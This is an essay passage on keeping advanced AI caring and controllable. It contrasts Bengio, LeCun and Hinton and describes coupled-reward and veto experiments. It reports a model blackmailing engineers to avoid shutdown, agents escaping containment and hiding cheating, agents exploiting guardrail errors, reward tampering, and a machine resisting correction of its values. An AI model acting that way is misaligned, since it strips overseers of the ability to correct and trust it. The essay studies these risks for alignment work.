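There is some evidence of this behaviour in current models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, in some test scenarios, tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

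These cases don't show whether the models protect themselves as a means to a goal or because they imitate people, who usually don't want to die. Researchers could test this by giving a model a job that will go better if a newer model takes over. A model that protects itself only to get the job done should hand it over. If it resists, imitation is the better explanation, and rewording its goals may not fix the problem.

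### LeCun's hardwired objectives

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, reaches the opposite conclusion to Bengio's. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes his reply: "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective." He agrees that language models are unsafe, but says this is because they lack objectives and so merely imitate the people who wrote their training text.

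The first part of this reply is only partly convincing. The hurricane model is very useful, and although it had an objective during training, it doesn't pursue one when it makes a forecast. LeCun is more convincing about assistants that have to act.

Yann LeCun proposes "objective-driven AI", in which a system predicts the results of possible actions, scores them, and carries out the plan that best meets the objectives people gave it, subject to guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he considers empathy and submission to humans the two essential guardrails. The Decoder also reports some of his simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

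If this worked, it would answer Omohundro's argument. The agent could still calculate that avoiding a shutdown helps with the bills, but it could not choose a plan that resisted its owner, because any such plan would break a guardrail.

A guardrail can only block harm that the system predicts. Bengio points out that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail may find the cases the guardrail gets wrong. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and the agent's search covers 100,000 harmful plans, about ten will get through. The agent will choose one of them if it scores best on the goal. Bengio proposes training the agent and guardrail together, so that the agent avoids plans the guardrail is uncertain about.

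Empathy is also much harder to specify than the position of a knife. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* discusses the module that would contain the machine's basic drives. One suggestion is that the machine should "feel good" when it perceives joy in people nearby. But Maria's father may look equally happy whether his test results are good or the assistant has lied about them. Submission and empathy can also conflict. If he tells the assistant to stop reminding him about his tablets, the submission guardrail favours obeying him, while the empathy guardrail favours reminding him again. Someone still has to decide which takes priority in LeCun's design.

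### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the "godfathers of AI", doubts that people can keep a much more intelligent system submissive. He told CNN that such a system will replace people if it doesn't parent them. In a speech in August 2025, he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would treat people as its babies (Fortune, 2025).

According to illuminem, his reason is that a mother and her baby are the only working model of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He repeated the proposal in 2026, at a New York conference covered by TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) and in a lecture in Vienna. In September he warned that AI may develop subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main concern of current systems is "to achieve whatever goal you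 give them".

A carer has an advantage over an agent in Maria's case. Maria can't list everything that might go wrong for her father, and an assistant that cared about him would look for problems she hadn't mentioned. But an agent could do much of this if she gave it a broad goal, such as checking every day that he is all right and telling her if he isn't. Hinton's proposal matters more when nobody can reliably correct the assistant, because its concern for people would then have to last without supervision.

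According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that machines lack the chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms on which maternal instincts in people depend. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could have a mother's feelings just because someone trained it to talk like a mother. It is a weaker objection to building a machine that does a mother's job. Numan (2016), in *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*, defines parental behaviour by its effect, which is to make an infant of the same species more likely to survive. The definition doesn't include hormones, even though they help produce the behaviour in mammals.

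*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a response that agrees with Thagard but says that biochemistry isn't the whole issue. According to the response, an attentive AI is easier to imagine than a maternal one. Attentiveness may be most of what Maria's father needs.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that a baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, but she still controls what it eats, what it wears and where it lives. Parents overrule children all the time, often rightly, as when a toddler runs towards a road. There is less reason to overrule an 84-year-old who wants whisky with his dinner. A machine carer that considered only his health would take the whisky away, and if it were much more capable than his family, they might be unable to stop it. Children also grow up and take over their own decisions, but people might never do so if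 the machine remained far more capable than they were.

Mothers also favour their own children. An assistant attached in this way to Maria's father might jump the queue to get him a scarce medicine and leave another patient without it. And some parents neglect their children, so copying the human instinct wouldn't guarantee care. In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré questions whether a maternal instinct exists.

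Nobody knows how to install such a drive in a very capable AI. Hinton answered "Not really" in November 2025 when someone asked him whether work on it had begun.

### Feeding a hungry partner

To count as a drive, care would have to turn somebody else's need into one of the machine's own. Yoshida and Man (2024) did this in a small experiment with simulated agents that earn homeostatic reward, which they get when their own needs fall. They reported it in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* and expanded the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*.

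The simplest version imitates a study in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and can't act. Each is either fed or hungry. At every step, the Possessor eats the food or passes it. Eating keeps the Possessor fed. Passing feeds the Partner, but a fed Possessor then has a 10% chance of becoming hungry. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

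Being fed gives an agent a drive of 0.05 and being hungry gives it a drive of 3.00. The coupled Possessor's total drive is

$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

with *w* set at 0.5, so the Partner's hunger counts half as much as its own. The table shows the average reward for the next step alone, leaving out the scaling factor. Its last column is hypothetical, since Yoshida and Man didn't test *w* = 2.

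| Possessor and Partner | Eat | Pass, *w* = 0 | Pass, *w* = 0.5 | Pass, *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed and hungry | 0 | −0.29 | 1.18 | 5.59 |
| Both hungry | 2.94 | 0 | 1.47 | 5.89 |

Without coupling, the Possessor never benefits from passing food. When the coupling weight *w* is 0.5, it does best to feed itself first and then its hungry Partner. Hinton has said that AI must "care about us more than it cares about itself", which would require a *w* above 1.

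Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor, training each 20 times. One had only its own needs, and another could also observe the Partner's state. Neither learned to share, so knowing about the Partner's hunger wasn't enough to produce help. A third had the coupling but couldn't observe the Partner, so it passed food often and indiscriminately. The fourth had both and passed food more selectively, when the Partner was hungry. The same basic difference appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor, and when both agents moved around a field and one could become too weak to move.

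That result follows largely from the rewards. Only the coupled agents gained anything from the Partner's meals, so it would have been surprising if the others had shared. A Possessor with no needs of its own, rewarded only for keeping the Partner fed, would probably share at least as well, because it would never have a reason to eat first. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's objective has to include concern for another in some form, but not that this concern has to work through the agent's own drives.

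The later paper also removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's state. Each agent displayed its condition as five numbers, a crude facial expression. The Possessor learned to read its own display, then read the Partner's the same way. In the corridor, the pair lasted about 2,800 steps when the Possessor had both kinds of empathy, about 1,200 when it hadn't been trained to read displays, and 340 when it could read them but lacked the coupling. The method works because both agents produce expressions in exactly the same way. An assistant has no hunger of its own to learn from, so it would have to recognize an old man's hunger from other evidence.

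The experiment also differs greatly from Hinton's proposal. The Partner has one need, wants exactly what is good for it, and never asks the Possessor to stop. Yoshida and Man set *w* themselves, and the Possessor cannot change it.

### Whether a machine would keep its care

A much more capable machine might be able to change *w*. In the example above, a hungry Partner adds 1.5 to the Possessor's drive. The Possessor can remove nearly all of this by passing food, or all of it by setting *w* to zero, after which it would never have to share again.

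An agent that tries to get as much reward as possible would prefer to change the setting. Bengio and colleagues call this reward tampering, and report that an AI developer has seen a model try it and fail. But an agent that judges the change by its present goals would reject it, because it would predict that the Partner will starve. Omohundro expects most advanced systems to judge such changes this way, and Hinton thinks that a caring system could switch off its care but wouldn't want to. Which kind of agent a developer gets depends on the training, and good behaviour while the agent can't reach the setting doesn't show which kind it is.

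In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tries to make care last by protecting it from the machine's other rewards. A "mother" network first supervises a "child" network in a tiny simulated world where people get thirsty and the water is sometimes poisoned. If the child proposes something harmful, the simulation carries out the mother's choice instead. The child learns to score actions by how acceptable they are for the person affected. Once the mother leaves, the child can choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring action if none does.

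Balogh shows why the limit has to be a veto. Suppose the child multiplied each action's reward by its acceptability instead. In a simplified one-step case using the paper's values, bringing water has a reward of 3 and an acceptability of 1, while ignoring the request has an acceptability of 0.2. The child would choose any game with a reward above 15 over helping the thirsty person. With the veto, the child's enjoyment of the game wouldn't matter. In the tests, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

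This is closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother's love, because care restricts what the child may do and the child's own reward decides the rest. It also relies on a hand-written list of harms and on keeping the veto out of the child's reach. Balogh says no general result shows that the child would choose to keep the mechanism.

If a machine chose to protect its care, it would also protect any mistakes in that care. An assistant that equated the father's welfare with a long life might resist when Maria tried to teach it that he would prefer a shorter life at home. As long as people can correct an assistant, his welfare is safer as a goal that he and Maria can revise than as a drive the assistant defends against them.
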